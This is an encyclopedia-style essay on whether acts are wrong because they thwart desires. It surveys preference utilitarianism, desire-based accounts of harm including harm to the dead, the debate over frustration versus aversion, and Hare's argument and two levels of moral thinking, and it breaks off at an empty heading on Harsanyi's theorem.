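# Desire-satisfaction accounts of harm and wrongdoing: are acts wrong because they thwart what people want?

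## What does it mean to call an act wrong because it thwarts desires?

Some moral philosophers hold that an act is wrong when it thwarts more or stronger desires than it fulfils. An act thwarts a desire when it prevents what someone wants from happening. If a landlord evicts a family to make room for a car park, then on this view whether the eviction is wrong depends on how the family's thwarted desires compare, in number and strength, with the desires it fulfils for the landlord and motorists. This explanation requires no separate facts about rights or divine commands.

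The best-known version is preference utilitarianism, which R. M. Hare, Peter Singer and John Harsanyi defended in the later twentieth century. Singer's principle is, roughly, to do whatever best furthers the preferences of everyone affected. Alonzo Fyfe's desirism, a related but less familiar view, applies the test to desires first and to acts only through them.

### Well-being, harm and wrongness

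People often confuse this view with two others that use the same vocabulary. According to a desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well for them to the extent that their desires are satisfied. A desire account of harm adds that to harm someone is to thwart their desires, or at least those that bear on their well-being. A desire account of wrongness is the view that acts are wrong because they thwart desires, and it is the only one of the three that bears directly on what anyone ought to do.

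John Rawls held something close to the desire theory of well-being but rejected the desire account of wrongness. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, recounts that Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, the plan that best realises their more fundamental desires. Yet Rawls was one of utilitarianism's leading critics, and judged institutions by principles of justice instead of by a total of satisfied desires. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divided utilitarianism into welfarism (judge states of affairs by people's welfare alone), sum-ranking (add the individual welfares together) and consequentialism (judge acts by the states of affairs they lead to). Rawls's views are consistent because believing that a good life is one in which you get what you want does not by itself commit someone to any of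 these three claims.

An act can thwart a desire, and perhaps harm someone, without being wrong. A candidate who wins a job may thwart what the runner-up wanted most without wronging anybody. Segers, Pennings and Mertes, in *Assessing the normative significance of desire satisfaction*, say it is contested when a desire becomes important enough to give its owner a claim on other people. They hold that some desires do ground an obligation to help, which other considerations can outweigh, and that whether a desire does so depends on how it relates to living a reasonably valuable life. A desire-satisfaction account of well-being also need not treat thwarted desires as harms. You could think that getting what you want is good for you and still deny that failing to get it is bad in itself. Heathwood, in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, takes this possibility seriously and offers a new argument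 for the rival view that what is bad for you is getting what you are averse to.

It is also possible to hold the account of wrongness without a theory of well-being at all. The American philosopher William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), went straight from desire to obligation. Take any demand that any creature makes, James argued, and ask why nobody should meet it. The only possible answer is that some other creature demands the opposite. "Any desire is imperative to the extent of its amount," James wrote, and whether the creature ends up better off plays no part in the argument. A modern cousin of this position turns up in Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, who distinguish two readings of preference utilitarianism. On one, what has value is the satisfaction of a preference. On the other, which Rabinowicz defends, value belongs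 to the states of affairs that people prefer: if people want a forest to survive, the forest's survival is the valuable thing. (The reviewers in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service found neither reading plausible.)

Still, many defenders accept the claims together, and Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, set out all three: a person's welfare is the fulfilment of their desires; the value of a world depends only on who has how much welfare in it; and everyone ought to bring about as much value as they can, and it is wrong not to. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true, so an objection to one may not affect the rest.

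In *Morality without Categoricity*, Ventham argues for a view with a very similar name, that a person's moral obligations necessarily connect to that person's own desires. That view concerns what gives the agent a reason to be moral. On the accounts discussed here, an act's wrongness depends on the desires of everyone it affects, whether or not the agent cares about them.

### Desire, strength and satisfaction

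A desire here is an attitude of wanting something to be the case, such as that the rain hold off or that a daughter pass her exam. A preference ranks one such state above another. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls action-based theories of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Heathwood points to a narrower sense, in which people want only what genuinely appeals to them, and suggests that this sense may be the one that matters for well-being. People can also want something without having it in mind. For example, most people want not to have false beliefs about their friends, though they seldom think about it. Fehige and Wessels count such standing dispositions in full.

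Theorists usually count only desires for things people want for their own sake. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip. She got the snow she wanted, but it did her no good, so it seems a mistake to count it as a benefit.

Desires are supposed to be weighed mainly by their strength. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* illustrates the standard idea with a gardener who wants the tulips to have survived the winter. If they did, the gardener's life goes better, plausibly in proportion to the strength of the desire. Mariqueo-Russell argues that a desire theory does better if a desire's weight depends on both its average strength and how long the person has held it, so that a passing craving does not count as much as a lifelong ambition. Fehige and Wessels list how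 to measure strength among the challenges their own theory faces. There is no agreed unit for strength or weight, so the numbers used below are placeholders.

"Satisfaction" is the word most likely to mislead, because it ordinarily names a feeling. Here, as Fehige and Wessels define it, if Mary desires that something be the case, her desire is fulfilled if and only if it is the case, and frustrated if and only if it is not. Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, also states that neither satisfaction nor frustration requires any feeling, belief or knowledge. Suppose Mary, on her deathbed, makes you promise in secret to get her novel published. She dies content, and you throw the manuscript away. She got all the pleasure that believing you could give her, but you thwarted her desire, because she wanted the novel to be published, not to believe that it would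 be.

The case also shows how desire theories differ from hedonism, the view that only pleasure or happiness is good in itself for a person. A hedonist sees no loss in throwing the manuscript away, except for any pleasure it might have given readers. The two views also disagree about the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasure in place of contact with real life. Hedonists don't think that pleasure is good because we want it. As *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) points out, that would make hedonism a kind of desire theory.

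The definition of satisfaction does not quite work for desires that lapse. *Desire and Satisfaction* discusses Tom, who wants to eat, stops wanting to, and goes to bed without eating. Under the definition, his desire to eat is frustrated, which seems wrong because he no longer had it by bedtime. Anyone who weighs desires therefore needs a rule for such cases.

### Adding up desires

With those pieces in place, the account of wrongness becomes a sum. For an act *a*, add the strengths of the desires it fulfils and subtract the strengths of the desires it thwarts:

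$$B(a) = \sum_{\text{fulfilled}} s_i - \sum_{\text{thwarted}} s_j$$

*s* stands for the strength of a desire and *B* for the balance. In the simplest version, the act is wrong if *B* is below zero.

The phrase "more or stronger desires" does not by itself imply this formula. Suppose an act fulfils one desire of strength 6 and thwarts two of strength 4. If only the strongest desire counts, the act is permitted, because 6 is greater than 4. If strengths add up, it is wrong, because 6 − 8 = −2. Counting desires without regard to strength is a third rule, and the three rules can disagree in several ways.

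| The act fulfils | The act thwarts | Strongest desire wins | Larger number wins | Strengths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one desire of 6 | two of 4 | permitted | wrong | wrong (−2) |
| one desire of 6 | two of 2 | permitted | wrong | permitted (+2) |
| three desires of 3 | one of 5 | wrong | permitted | permitted (+4) |

Even careful writers shift between these rules. Within a few lines James recommends satisfying "as many demands as we can", which counts desires, and choosing the act that awakens "the least sum of dissatisfactions", which sounds like adding up their strengths. The second phrase also mentions only thwarted desires, but this doesn't change which act ranks best if the set of desires is fixed and each one is either fulfilled or thwarted. Call their total strength *S* and the strength thwarted *T*. The strength fulfilled is then *S* − *T*, and the balance of fulfilled over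 thwarted is *S* − 2*T*, so the act that thwarts least also has the best balance. This no longer holds in general once an act can create or remove desires, because *S* can then differ between options.

Accounts also differ on whether an act's wrongness depends on the alternatives. Suppose a council can spend its money on a footbridge, with a balance of +2, or on a clinic, with a balance of +5. The footbridge is permitted on the simple balance, because it fulfils more than it thwarts, but wrong for a maximiser, because something better was available. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, examines the same distinction in the older utilitarian tradition, where the quantities are pleasure and pain. Several commentators have read Jeremy Bentham as a simple balancer, for whom an act is right if it produces more pleasure than pain. G. E. Moore gave a maximising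 formula, on which an act is right only when nothing else the agent could have done would have caused more pleasure. Gustafsson argues that Bentham was also a maximiser, but an unusual one who compared each act only with not doing it.

A worse problem than leniency is that the simple balance can make every available option wrong. Gustafsson describes a choice in which acting produces one unit of pain, refraining produces two, and neither produces any pleasure. Both options have a negative balance, so the agent does wrong either way. With desires, this would happen very often. Suppose three heirs want to put a shared house to three incompatible uses, and each heir's desire has strength 4. Every use fulfils 4 and thwarts 8, for a balance of −4. The simple balance therefore makes all three uses wrong, whereas a maximising view can permit any of them because they tie. This looks like a decisive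 reason to prefer some comparative version. James adopts one, as do Fehige and Wessels.

Comparing desires does not settle how satisfaction should be distributed between people. Fehige and Wessels deliberately leave open whether only the total matters, whether gains to the worse off count for more, or whether equality has value of its own. Sen and Williams question whether the strength of a desire should be the measure at all. They suggest that one might accept that nothing matters unless somebody wants it, without accepting that it matters in proportion to how much they want it. In their example, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. It does not follow that the stronger desire has the greater moral claim.

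### Why people hold it, and where it came from

The theory is appealing partly because it needs no values beyond what people already care about. It can also explain why other proposed goods, such as friendship and knowledge, seem valuable. As Heathwood observes, nearly everyone wants them, so a world in which desires are satisfied will contain a good deal of both. The theory also fits the common belief that nothing can be good for a person who would be indifferent to it even when rational and fully aware of it.

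Moral questions also become partly factual. James thought that the moral philosopher must "wait on facts" and treat social arrangements as experiments, to be judged by how much outcry or appeasement follows. He listed slavery among the institutions that had slowly given way to complaints. We can get the numbers in the table above by finding out what people want and how much they want it, but we can't determine which column to use that way.

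Another argument is that desire-satisfaction accounts respect each person's own aims. Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy" and held that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This supports the theory of well-being more strongly than it supports the account of wrongness, because a person's aims can be outweighed once the strengths of everyone's desires are added together. Sen and Williams complain that individuals then count for no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national fuel consumption.

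The view is old, but for most of its history it had more critics than supporters. In Plato's *Gorgias*, it is Socrates' opponent Callicles who recommends letting one's desires grow and satisfying them all. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people call good whatever they desire, and Heathwood notes that many writers therefore count him as an early desire theorist. John Stuart Mill claimed that the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it, a claim *Mill's Utilitarianism* discusses in its own section. Mill used it to argue for happiness, so he was treating desire as evidence of value, not as its source. The welfare economist A. C. Pigou likewise still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used desires, as revealed by what people will pay, only to measure it. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and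 took being well off to be getting what you prefer. Harsanyi inherited that change, and by the early 1980s Singer and Hare had brought preference-based accounts of well-being into moral philosophy.

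## Is a thwarted desire always a harm?

Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, sets out the simplest version of the desire account of harm, the Desire Principle. Under this principle, an act or event harms a person if it makes false something the person wants to be true. If you want Charlie to empty the litter box tomorrow and Charlie leaves it full, Charlie harms you. The philosopher David Boonin relies on this principle in *Dead Wrong* (2019).

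The harm may be slight, and something else may outweigh it. Philosophers call a harm in one respect a *pro tanto* harm. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The goal and her bonus may leave her better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm.

Asker points out that the principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so other things might harm people too. Anyone who thinks that harm consists in thwarted desires needs the stronger claim that thwarting a desire always harms and that nothing else does. There are well-known counterexamples to both parts of this claim.

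### Other accounts of harm

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), understood harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things they have a stake in. A passing want is not enough to give someone a stake. In a case that Lukas quotes, someone spreads a libel about you among people whose good opinion you cherish, and you never find out. Feinberg held that this injures you because you have an interest in a good reputation itself, as well as in avoiding hurt feelings and lost income. The Desire Principle implies the same. Feinberg also distinguished setbacks from wrongs, and some wrongs may harm nobody.

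Much other work on harm starts from how well off the victim is. Unruh distinguishes comparative accounts, on which people suffer harm when they are worse off, from non-comparative accounts, on which they suffer harm when they are badly off. "Worse off" can mean worse off than they would have been without some event (the counterfactual version) or than they were before (the temporal version). The table applies these accounts to three of Unruh's cases. It also applies the Desire Principle, assuming each victim wanted the better outcome.

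| Case | Worse off than otherwise | Worse off than before | Badly off | Desire Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, tries them out and keeps them | harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Al breaks Tim's nose, which someone else would have broken anyway | no harm | harm | harm | harm |
| A professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points | harm | harm | no harm | harm |

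Unruh thinks that Tim and the professor suffer harm and Robin does not, which favours the temporal version. But that version fails for a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh therefore holds that people suffer harm if either they are in a bad state or their well-being is lower than it was before. In *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), Zhou defends a different alternative to the counterfactual version, on which an event harms people by causing them to be worse off. In a survey of the field, *What Harm Means* (2026), Zhou reports significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

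The case of Robin's golf clubs is awkward for a desire account. Unruh observes that losses generally give people a claim to compensation and missed benefits do not, and explains this by saying that only the losses are harms. The Desire Principle doesn't distinguish between the two. It handles the case of Tim's nose better, but Asker notices a conflict in that case, because Boonin also accepts the counterfactual version. Making the two consistent requires adding the condition that, without the event, the thing wanted would have been true and the person would still have wanted it. With that condition, the principle no longer implies that Al harms Tim.

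### Desires about strangers and distant facts

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which Parfit thought implausible. If the stranger dies instead, the Desire Principle implies that the disease has harmed Parfit too, even though Parfit never hears of the death and may have forgotten the meeting.

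Lukas lists odder examples, such as wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. It is hard to believe that a person's life goes worse because Napoleon preferred another colour.

One reply is to count only some desires. Asker notes that the Desire Principle can take this form, and that theorists commonly exclude ill-informed and irrational desires as well. But according to *Hidden Desires* (2022), it is unclear how a desire theory can exclude remote desires in a principled way. One proposal is to count only desires about one's own life. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues that this excludes too much, because people's lives seem to go better or worse with the fortunes of their children, or even of their football team. The proposal can also include too much. If a desire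 counts whenever it contains an "I", then "that I help you learn to ride a bike" counts, even though half of what I want is something for you.

Lukas recommends accepting the result instead. On Lukas's theory, what is good for Parfit is the recovery together with his wanting it, rather than the recovery alone, which makes the conclusion a little less strange. Lukas also stresses that the theory's breadth makes it attractive. It can explain why a man is badly off if his family and colleagues secretly despise him, however happy he feels. It can also explain the harm to Feinberg's Judy, who spends thirty years building an institution that collapses a month before her death, while her friends hide the news from her. In both Judy's case and the case of Napoleon's colour, a person has a desire that is not satisfied and never finds out. But most people would say that Judy had a stake in her institution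 and that nobody now has a stake in Napoleon's taste. Feinberg's account fits that judgement better than the unrestricted principle does, although "stake" then needs its own explanation.

This dispute about harm need not settle what counts towards wrongness. On William James's view, Parfit's wish for the stranger could count even if the stranger's death does Parfit no harm. A theory that explains wrongness in terms of welfare has to decide whether the wish counts towards Parfit's welfare.

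Some nearer cases are also doubtful. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, describes a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud. Rabenberg denies that the order harms the child, though it goes against the child's will, and finds it strained to say that the parent inflicts a justified harm to prevent greater ones. Rabenberg is arguing against Shiffrin (2012), whose non-comparative account in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* takes a harm to be a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A defender of the Desire Principle can reply that the harm is very small. That seems acceptable in this case, though it stretches the word "harm".

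The principle also implies that exposing someone to a risk can harm them. Suppose a neighbour stores explosives and nothing goes wrong. If you wanted not to run that risk, the neighbour thwarted your desire and so harmed you. The dominant view is that exposure to a risk of harm is not itself a harm. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou argues that it can be when the risk is unwanted.

### Harming the dead

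If a person can be harmed without knowing it, perhaps they can also be harmed after they die. In Boonin's example, Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after her death her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. The Desire Principle doesn't require the victim to feel anything or still exist, so it implies that Ted harmed Alice by making false something she wanted to be true.

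But it is unclear when Ted harmed Alice, because after her death there seems to be nobody to harm. Asker, following Boonin, assumes that the harm falls while Alice was alive and had the desire. Ted's act settles whether that desire would come true, without changing anything she experienced. Lukas treats living people's desires about the future in the same way, so that a present wish that people flourish in the 29th century is already satisfied or frustrated, though nobody can yet tell which.

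People sometimes change their minds about what they want for the future. Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his 50th birthday. His tastes start to change the week before, and on the day he wants easy listening. If we play easy listening, the Desire Principle implies that we harm him.

Boonin replies that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Chris may have wanted rock music only if he would still want it on the day. If he no longer wants it then, his earlier desire lapses and is neither satisfied nor frustrated. (This could also deal with the case of Tom, who stopped wanting to eat before he went to bed hungry.) Other desires are unconditional, such as the young Parfit's desire to become a poet whether or not he would still want to when he grew up. If Chris's desire was of this kind, Boonin accepts that we harm him, but only in the sense that his life as a whole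 contains more frustration, since his life from the birthday onwards goes better.

Asker argues that this does not help in every case. Andy, who is nearly 80, wants Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* recited at his birthday party. After careful thought, he decides he wants her *On Aging* instead. Both desires are unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have desires about poetry. If each desire has a strength of 5, reciting either poem satisfies one desire and thwarts the other, for a balance of 5 − 5 = 0. The Desire Principle therefore implies that neither choice is better, but surely his family should recite the poem he last wanted. Boonin's distinction cannot break the tie, because Andy has no remaining desires about poems and both effects are on his life as a whole.

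Asker adds the condition, already proposed by others, that the person will not abandon the desire before the time it concerns. Andy abandoned his desire for *Still I Rise*, so thwarting it no longer counts as a harm. He lost his desire for *On Aging* because of the stroke, without abandoning it. Death would also have ended the desire without his abandoning it, so harm to the dead remains possible. Boonin thinks it ad hoc to treat losing a desire differently from giving it up. Asker compares desires with promises. If I promise to show your painting no matter what, and you then tell me that you no longer care, the promise stops binding me.

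Douglas Portmore raises a further problem. Suppose someone keeps switching between the two poems for their funeral. Which recital harms them then depends on which poem they happened to favour when they died. Or suppose someone abandons a lifelong ambition in a sudden infatuation with something else. It seems odd that thwarting the infatuation should be fully a harm when thwarting the ambition is no harm at all. Asker replies that we can restrict the principle again, to stable, long-standing desires, and that it is only a sufficient condition anyway. A defence of posthumous harm needs only some clear cases like Alice's and doesn't have to settle the others.

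That is a fair answer for Asker's purpose, but people who want to determine which acts are wrong by adding up thwarted desires cannot use it, because they must know whether each desire counts. Portmore's cases therefore remain a difficulty for them.

### Harm that seems to thwart nothing

The other half of the desire account, that nothing harms except by thwarting desires, faces two standard objections, and Mariqueo-Russell tries to answer both.

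Mark Overvold described a father who wants to kill himself so that the life insurance will pay for his children's education. This clearly looks like a sacrifice, but Overvold argued that a desire theory cannot treat it as one. The father acts voluntarily and knows the facts, so he is doing what he most wants on balance. He therefore satisfies more desire than he thwarts, and according to the theory he is better off.

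Heathwood replies by counting desires over a whole life. The father's death prevents all the satisfactions he would have had later, and that loss can exceed what he gains. This is convincing for the father, although most of the harm then lies in satisfactions that never come, not in desires that the act thwarts. The same shift matters for explaining what is wrong with killing. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that Heathwood's reply fits smaller sacrifices badly. If you spend a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when you would much rather be in the park, it feels like a sacrifice at the time, whatever happens to your desires next year.

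Mariqueo-Russell's explanation is that desires do not always motivate in proportion to their strength. Suppose your desire to help the campaign has strength 3 and your desire for the park has strength 5. You hand out leaflets because the weaker desire moves you more on this occasion. The balance is 3 − 5 = −2, so you are worse off, judged by your own desires. The same thing happens in weakness of will, for example when a person gives in to a small temptation and frustrates a stronger desire.

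The other objection, from Ian Tully, is that severe depression weakens or removes desires. A person who wants nothing has no desires to thwart, so a desire theory seems to imply that this terrible condition is not a harm. Mariqueo-Russell replies that depression often leaves desires in place and removes the motivation to act on them. One man quoted in the literature knew that his son's wedding would be emotional and that any strong emotion could trigger his depression, so he had electroshock therapy to prepare. When the day came, he could not get out of bed. "It broke my heart," he said. It would be perverse to deny that he wanted to go.

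This reply makes desires harder to weigh, and there were already few reliable ways to weigh them. If the strength of a desire can differ from how strongly it motivates, then what people choose, or what they would pay, is less reliable evidence of how much they want something. Mariqueo-Russell points out that the reply is compatible with most theories of desire, including those that treat desires as dispositions to act. It conflicts only with the view that a desire simply is a motivation.

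Andrew Spaid describes one remaining case, Jane, who knows that treatment would restore her desires but refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that people like Jane may have a desire to be badly off that frustrates their other desires, but admits that the idea is somewhat contrived. A few patients may have almost no desires left. Depression makes them worse off than they could be, because it deprives them of future satisfactions, but it does not put them in a state that is bad in itself. Mariqueo-Russell is willing to accept this because such cases are rare and our intuitions about them are less firm.

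Rabenberg's version is harder to accept. Bob is so depressed that he has no wishes at all, and someone breaks his arm. Surely that harms him. A desire theorist can point to what Bob will want to do with his arm when he recovers, but the harm seems to occur before then. It would be more natural to say that the arm hurts and Bob minds. If he does mind, he has an attitude, though not obviously a *desire* that anything be the case.

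### Not getting what you want, or getting what you are averse to

Desire theorists usually say that what is bad for you is having your desires frustrated. The rival view is that what is bad for you is getting something you are averse to. The two normally go together, because people tend to dislike going without what they want. Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, offers a case where one occurs without the other.

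Jason has wanted to be an architect for as long as he can remember. He has had expensive training, but he will never be good enough. Suppose this doesn't bother him, though he still wants to be an architect and would be delighted if it happened. On the frustration view, his failure is very bad for him because his desire is strong. On the aversion view, he misses a benefit but suffers no harm.

Kelley favours the aversion view. Many people are drawn to desire theories because they think nothing can be good for you if it doesn't appeal to you at all. Kelley thinks they should also accept the negative counterpart, that nothing can be bad for you in itself unless you have some negative attitude towards it.

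Heathwood also considers a case which suggests that a thwarted desire is a harm. On a cloudy day, a person who wants sun seems worse off than one who doesn't care. By the same reasoning, Jason seems worse off than a man with no interest in architecture. Heathwood suspects that we reach this verdict because we tacitly imagine that the person who wants sun also dislikes the clouds. He tests this with the reverse case. He dislikes the feeling of a shirt tag on his neck, but when he can't feel one, he is clearly no better off than he would be if he didn't care about tags. If an aversion does you no good when you escape its object, it would be surprising if a desire did you harm merely by going unfulfilled. Heathwood tentatively favors explaining harm by aversion rather than by unfulfilled desire, and allows that reasonable people can disagree.

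Wayne Sumner objects that there is nothing to disagree about, because being averse to rain is the same as wanting it not to rain. Heathwood answers with a very simple creature that tastes something foul and dislikes it, but cannot form the thought of the taste's absence. It has an aversion but no corresponding desire, and it is clearly badly off. The same could be true of Bob and his broken arm. Heathwood concedes that Sumner is right if "desire" means only a disposition to act, since the creature is disposed to make the taste stop. Kelley doubts even that, because people who want a friend to be punctual are delighted when he arrives on time, while people who are averse to his being late are relieved.

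Most desires probably contain both attraction and aversion, in unequal amounts. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* gives the example of someone who would hate to be covered in ants but takes little pleasure in being free of them. If not caring scores 0, being covered in ants scores, say, −5 and being free of them only +1. A wish to appear on television has the opposite pattern, with +5 for appearing and −1 for not appearing.

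The choice between the two views can change which act is right. Suppose one place is left on an architecture course, and Jason and a rival both want it with strength 5. Jason would not mind missing it, but the rival would, also with strength 5. On the frustration view the two options tie, because whoever gets the place gains 5 and the other loses 5. On the aversion view, giving the place to Jason yields 5 − 5 = 0, and giving it to the rival yields 5 − 0 = 5. A theory that adds up welfare in this way would therefore give the place to the rival, because Jason would not mind missing it.

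## How do preference utilitarians get from desires to right and wrong?

In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer holds that an act that goes against the preference of any being, human or not, is wrong unless opposing preferences outweigh that preference. McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, quotes this principle and Singer's main application of it, that killing a person who prefers to go on living is wrong, other things being equal. But a being with no idea of its own future cannot prefer to go on living, so the principle alone gives no objection to killing it painlessly. Singer addressed this by adding a second kind of value, the pleasure the being would otherwise have had.

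Read literally, the principle has the same defect as the simple balance of fulfilled over thwarted desires, because it makes all three of the heirs' plans for their shared house wrong. Elsewhere, Singer compares an act with its alternatives. In *Practical Ethics*, he describes classical utilitarians as calling an act right if it produces more happiness for everyone affected than any alternative. In an interview with Kendall, he kept that structure but judged consequences by preferences instead of happiness. It seems fairest to treat the principle about contrary preferences as shorthand for this comparative test.

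None of this explains why a stranger's preferences should count as much as your own, or why anyone should add preferences together. Singer took the theory from R. M. Hare, his mentor at Oxford, who thought the meaning of moral words was enough to establish it. John Harsanyi argued for it from the theory of rational choice. Singer kept the theory through three editions of the book before moving to hedonism.

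### Hare's argument from the word "ought"

Hare gave the argument its full form in *Moral Thinking* (1981), but an earlier example of his shows how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the example, in which a creditor can recover a debt only by having the debtor sent to prison. The creditor also owes money to someone who could do the same to him. Hare reasons in four steps about whether the creditor ought to send the debtor to prison.

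1. Moral judgements prescribe. If the creditor sincerely thinks "I ought to send him to prison", he is telling himself to do it.
2. Moral judgements are universalisable, which means that they apply to every situation with the same general features, whoever occupies which role. The creditor must therefore also prescribe that he go to prison himself if he is ever in the debtor's position.
3. To grasp the debtor's situation fully, the creditor has to imagine being in it with the debtor's own preferences. Doing so gives him an equally strong preference now about what should happen to him if he were there.
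4. The creditor now has preferences about what should happen to him in each role. He can prescribe for all of them at once only what those preferences favour on balance.

Suppose the creditor's desire to imprison the debtor has strength 3 and the debtor's desire to stay out of prison has strength 8. By the third step, the creditor acquires a desire of strength 8 not to go to prison if he is ever in the debtor's place. Both desires are now his own, and the second is stronger, so he cannot sincerely say that he ought to imprison the debtor. This holds whether or not he actually owes anyone money, because the judgement covers hypothetical cases too. If more people are affected, he does the same for each of them. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, quotes Hare's summary that the logic of moral concepts requires us "to pay attention equally to the equal preferences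 of all those affected".

This is an ambitious result, since Hare claims to have reached a complete moral theory without assuming anything moral. He allows that a person can escape the argument by declining to make any moral judgements at all.

Critics have questioned nearly every step. People often say that they ought to do something and then don't do it, which is odd if "ought" prescribes. Hare replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using the word in a weakened sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem about imagining yourself in another person's place. Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo. If supposing that I am Napoleon means taking on his preferences completely, then I can't prescribe his defeat, even if everyone else at Waterloo wanted it, and everyone affected by a decision would have a veto. In the debt case, the creditor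 could prescribe neither prison, which the debtor doesn't want, nor letting the debtor off, which the creditor doesn't want. Hare needs a weaker kind of identification, in which I give each person's preferences only as much weight as their strength warrants. But that is already how utilitarians treat preferences, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "I" or "ought" could require it.

Thomas Nagel (1982), reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, argued that the last step fails. His example is a libertarian who thinks it wrong to tax him to support destitute single mothers. The libertarian accepts that taxing other people would be just as wrong if he were such a mother himself, so he has universalised his judgement correctly. He knows that he would want the money in a destitute mother's position, but he denies that this settles what anyone ought to do. According to Nagel, you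 could equally reach universal prescriptions by asking what any person in the situation has reason to do, and some answers let people give extra weight to their own concerns. Even someone who starts from wants must choose how to combine them, and maximising satisfaction as though one were equally likely to occupy any position is only one way.

Nagel argues that Hare relied, without acknowledging it, on the moral intuition that I ought not to put my own smaller good ahead of someone else's greater good. Henry Sidgwick had openly based utilitarianism on this intuition a century earlier, and Nagel calls it perfectly respectable. Munzer also concludes that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition, and adds that ordinary people, and perhaps even philosophers, may be unable to tell their intuitions about words from their intuitions about morals.

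This objection looks correct, because even if the libertarian is wrong, he isn't misusing English. The objection doesn't refute preference utilitarianism, which can still defend the impartial premise as a moral claim. But Hare can no longer hope to show that anyone who disagrees has made an error of fact or logic.

Hare also left open which preferences the exercise should include. He leaned towards including all of them, which raises the problem of the fanatic and, for Harsanyi, of antisocial preferences. It also raises the question of whether only informed or "true" preferences should count. Time causes a separate difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it would be arbitrary to count a preference twice when two people hold it for a day but only once when one person holds it for two days. But if duration counts, a preference that someone held for decades and has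 since abandoned can override what they want now. For example, Andy, who changed his mind about which poem he wanted at his party, might have to hear the one he rejected.

### Two levels of moral thinking

Preference utilitarianism seems to permit terrible acts sometimes. In a standard example, a sheriff can prevent a mob from lynching several people by executing one innocent suspect. If the preferences the execution would satisfy outweigh those it would thwart, the theory apparently requires it.

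Hare answered by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, firm principles that they mostly learned as children, such as "do not kill" and "keep your promises". At the critical level, they weigh everyone's preferences in the way just described to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. Only a being with complete knowledge, unlimited speed and no bias could always think critically, and Hare called such a being an "archangel". He called someone who can think only intuitively a "prole". Real people alternate between the two roles.

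The archangel's calculations don't make good rules for everyone else. The benefit of people complying with a principle can differ from the benefit of their accepting it and trying to comply. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do better than a flat prohibition if people applied it accurately. But anyone who wants an affair has a motive to decide that a marriage is breaking up, so accepting the flat prohibition could work out better. Similarly, a sheriff who would never consider killing an innocent person will probably do more good over a career than one who works out each case. Critical thinking therefore supports the sheriff's refusal, and that attitude is what makes the example seem to count against the theory. Hare used the same division to defend a firm rule against slavery.

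Nagel agrees that an overwhelming revulsion against torture is better than a willingness to consider it case by case, and he doubts that Hare's theory would justify obvious atrocities in practice. He is less sure that the theory explains why they are wrong. Someone who refuses to betray a friend seems to be responding to the friend and the trust between them. According to Hare, the refusal is ultimately justified because an inflexible disposition against betrayal tends to satisfy preferences. Nagel finds it implausible that the more personal reason is an illusion, and the only ground for calling it one is the assumption that all moral justification is impartial.

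He also complains that Hare fits everyday principles to people's natural partiality. Hare wrote that he might have much more exacting principles if he were as saintly as Mother Teresa. But if those principles would satisfy more preferences overall, then by his own theory Hare seems obliged to adopt them, however unwilling he is.

Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie asked whether one person can think at both levels. Someone who finds lying repugnant sees the lie itself as bad, but when thinking critically sees that repugnance as a useful device for satisfying preferences. Hare replied that a commander in battle can keep in mind the details of tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of warfare. The comparison works for rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop serving victory. But Hare wanted everyday principles to be firmer than that, so that people feel some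 compunction even when they are right to break them. A sheriff who remembers why he has a rule against killing the innocent also knows that the rule has exceptions and that the case before him might be one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

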